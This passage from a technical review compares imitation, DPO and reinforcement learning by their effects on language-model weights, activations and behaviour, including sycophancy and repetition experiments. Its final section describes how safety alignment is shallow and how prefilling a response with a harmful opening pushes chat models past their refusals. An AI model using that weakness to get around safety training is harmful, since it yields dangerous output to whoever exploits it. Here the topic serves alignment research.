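A small change can be a shallow edit, or it can be an efficient way to use a skill the model already had. Suppose a model already has two internal signals. One, $a$, is 1 when a request fits more than one entry in a table, and the other, $t$, is 1 when the prompt contains a financial table. The model's probability of asking a clarifying question is

$$P(\text{ask})=\sigma(-3+w_a a+w_t t)$$

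Before training, both weights are zero and the model asks a clarifying question 5% of the time. If training raises either $w_a$ or $w_t$ to 5, the model asks about 88% of the time when a financial table makes "the margin" ambiguous, and the two edits are equally small. But when the table lists only one margin, the model asks 5% of the time if $w_a$ was raised and 88% if $w_t$ was raised. This is because raising $w_a$ connects an existing ability to recognise ambiguity with asking, while raising $w_t$ teaches the model to ask whenever the prompt contains a financial table.

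Switching off the ambiguity signal would distinguish these models in a way that measuring the size of the edit would not, because only the first model would stop asking questions. The toxicity studies used similar interventions, but on single continuations of a prompt rather than on a procedure that runs over several turns. The superficial alignment hypothesis leaves the same question open.

### Imitation and DPO on the same data

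In the log-linear model, features that both responses share cancel out of the DPO step. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a similar pattern in real networks of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. On 1,000 pairs from a public preference dataset, more than 90% of the weight gradients were near zero for DPO, compared with 4% to 20% for imitation of the chosen responses. The paper attributes this to tokens that both responses share, especially near the beginning.

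This is good evidence that DPO's training signal is more selective. It doesn't show that the signal captures the intended behaviour, because differences in length or formatting between the preferred and rejected responses also remain in it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, followed the two methods through training. They took Llama 3.1 8B and two behaviours, getting stuck in repeated text and agreeing with a user's mistaken view. Imitation trained on one side of each pair and DPO on both. For each behaviour, the researchers picked out a few dozen units whose activity distinguished it, then found the main directions in which that activity varied. They compared the directions before and after training with

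$$S=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\vartheta_i$$

where $\vartheta_1,\dots,\vartheta_k$ are the angles between the two sets of $k$ directions. A score of 1 means that the model still represents the behaviour along the same directions. The average was 0.745 after imitation and 0.939 after DPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that imitation tends to rewrite the internal structure behind a behaviour, while DPO mostly changes how much the model uses it.

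The behaviour of the trained models makes that conclusion doubtful. In the table, higher rates mean more repetition or more agreement with the user.

| Training | Repetition: $S$ | Repetition: rate | Sycophancy: $S$ | Sycophancy: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, to increase the behaviour | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Imitation, to reduce it | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| DPO, to increase it | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
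| DPO, to reduce it | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

Imitation changed both behaviours substantially in the intended direction. DPO produced little difference between the two sycophancy runs, and the model trained to prefer repetition repeated itself slightly less than the one trained to avoid it. DPO used a learning rate 20 times smaller than imitation's and between 10% and 60% as many steps. The internal structure may have stayed intact because the model had learned so little.

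The checkpoints support this explanation. After 6 of the 60 DPO steps, the two opposite sycophancy runs were equally sycophantic and had the same $S$ of 0.950. So most of the fall from 1 happened before the runs began to differ, and some of it may be measurement error. DPO had more effect when it followed imitation. With the same small learning rate, it raised the repetition rate of the model trained to repeat itself from 0.72 to 0.94, and $S$ fell further, from 0.69 to 0.60. So DPO does not always preserve the structure it starts from. As in the pirate experiment, it needed a model that already produced the behaviour.

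In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) compared how six training methods change a model's weights. They used each method to train Qwen3 4B on a teacher model's solutions to about 40,000 mathematics problems, four per problem, by adjusting a small set of added weights. Imitating all the solutions and imitating only the correct ones changed the weights in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.98). DPO changed them in a direction nearly unrelated to either (about 0.06).

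Models can behave alike even when training has changed their weights in different directions. This happened when the researchers repeated imitation with another random starting point for the added weights, and the similarity between the two runs was between 0.07 and 0.36. Starting points can't explain DPO's result, because all six methods shared one in the main comparison, but the repeated run shows that similarity is a poor guide to what a model has learned. DPO also had a learning rate ten times smaller than the other methods and used only 1,800 pairs, while they used about 75,000 examples. A tenfold change in learning rate alone lowered the similarity between two imitation runs to about 0.55.

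On school mathematics problems, the original model scored 94.0%, the imitation-trained model 87.6% and the DPO model 94.2%. DPO preserved a skill that imitation damaged, but barely improved it. In an earlier set of runs, all nine of the DPO model's correct solutions to competition problems included a step that checked the answer, while none of the imitation model's three did. The two models seem to follow different procedures, but without the same count for the original model, it is unclear whether DPO taught checking or imitation suppressed it.

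### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the Qwen3 14B base model on mathematics in two ways. In one, the model imitated correct solutions from a larger Qwen model, with or without long reasoning traces. In the other, it was trained with GRPO, which rewarded its own correct answers.

The researchers measured how far token choices had moved by having each trained model write answers and checking how the original model ranked each token. The average token dropped 10.6 places in rank after imitation without traces and 0.98 after reinforcement learning. On instruction-following prompts, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.283 after imitation and 0.019 after reinforcement learning.

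When asked to write a resignation email, for example, the model trained on reasoning traces chose 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The reinforcement learning model chose 14 such tokens. The first model had carried wording from mathematics into a task that didn't need it, as we would expect if it had learned surface form. However, the counts aren't adjusted for length, and the first model writes much longer text. Ren and colleagues also found that models with a similar loss of instruction following could recover with longer training.

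The activation measurements are harder to interpret, because shifts of similar size can accompany very different changes in ability. Huan and colleagues found the two directions along which each model's internal states varied most and measured how far the average state had moved. On mathematics, it moved 19.2 units after imitation of reasoning traces and 8.5 after reinforcement learning. On tasks that need little reasoning, it moved almost equally far, by 38.2 and 36.9 units, but the average score on those tasks fell from 45.7 to 21.1 after imitation and rose to 53.2 after reinforcement learning.

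The study changed the source of the responses along with the loss. Nikolich and colleagues partly separated the two by running GRPO first on the teacher's fixed solutions and then on the model's own. With fixed solutions, the weight change had a similarity of about 0.74 to the one produced by imitation, and accuracy on school mathematics fell to 87.3%. With the model's own solutions, the similarity was 0.025 and accuracy stayed at 93.7%. The second run was shorter, but the result suggests that on-policy data account for much of the difference that people attribute to reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) similarly argues that DPO puts less pressure on a network to use new internal pathways than on-policy methods do, because its pairs come from a fixed dataset. This agrees with the finding in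 *RL's Razor* that on-policy data, rather than wrong answers, protected old skills.

How large a change looks also depends on how it is measured. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 1B by imitation on four separate tasks. After 2,000 examples of one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the activations in a late layer still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original model's. Chopra then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few active features, many of which people can label. The similarity between the two sets of features was only 0.557.

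Four of the ten disturbed features that Chopra singled out in the late layer concerned programming, which had nothing to do with the task. This suggests that imitation changes more than it needs to, but ten features are a small sample, and a feature that switches on at a threshold can exaggerate a small shift. The study included no DPO run, so it doesn't show that preference training is more precise.

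Larger weight changes can come with smaller activation changes. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) compared two versions of imitation training for mathematics. The version that changed the weights more (0.60% against 0.50%) changed the activations on the same prompts less in every layer.

### The first few tokens

Safety training is the clearest example of a change whose shallowness affects behaviour. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the pretrained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their safety-trained chat versions. They fed both versions the same harmful answers and measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token. The difference was largest over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

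Starting a response with a refusal was enough to make even the pretrained models look safe. The pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead started a chat model's response with the opening of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as that opening got longer.

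Qi and colleagues explain why both imitation and preference training might mainly change the first few tokens of a response. Imitation data lack examples that begin a harmful answer and then refuse, because people don't write demonstrations that way. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what it would write after one. The chat models in the study had been trained with a mixture of methods, and the study did not measure the stages separately, so it doesn't show whether imitation or preference training is shallower.

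*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that standard DPO on its own made unsafe text less likely well into a response, with an average suppression of 3.3 between tokens 20 and 100. Presenting the training data in stages, with the same family of methods, raised the average to 9.0. The depth of the effect therefore depends partly on how developers organise the preference data. Qi and colleagues also made safety training deeper by adding examples that start with a harmful answer and then turn to a refusal. Like DAgger's corrections, these examples teach the model what to do after a mistake.

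A change concentrated in the first few tokens is not always superficial. When a user's request for a margin is ambiguous, the model's opening words usually determine whether it asks for clarification or guesses, so a model that had learned exactly the right rule might change little else. A more informative test would be to place an unconfirmed guess in the model's second turn and check whether it corrects the guess in its third.

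A model that continues after a harmful opening may still have the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn partway through harmful responses and read the model's internal state there. The further the response had gone, the more clearly that state distinguished harmful from harmless text. The state at the response's last token gave a much weaker signal. Training had not reliably connected this information to what the model wrote next.
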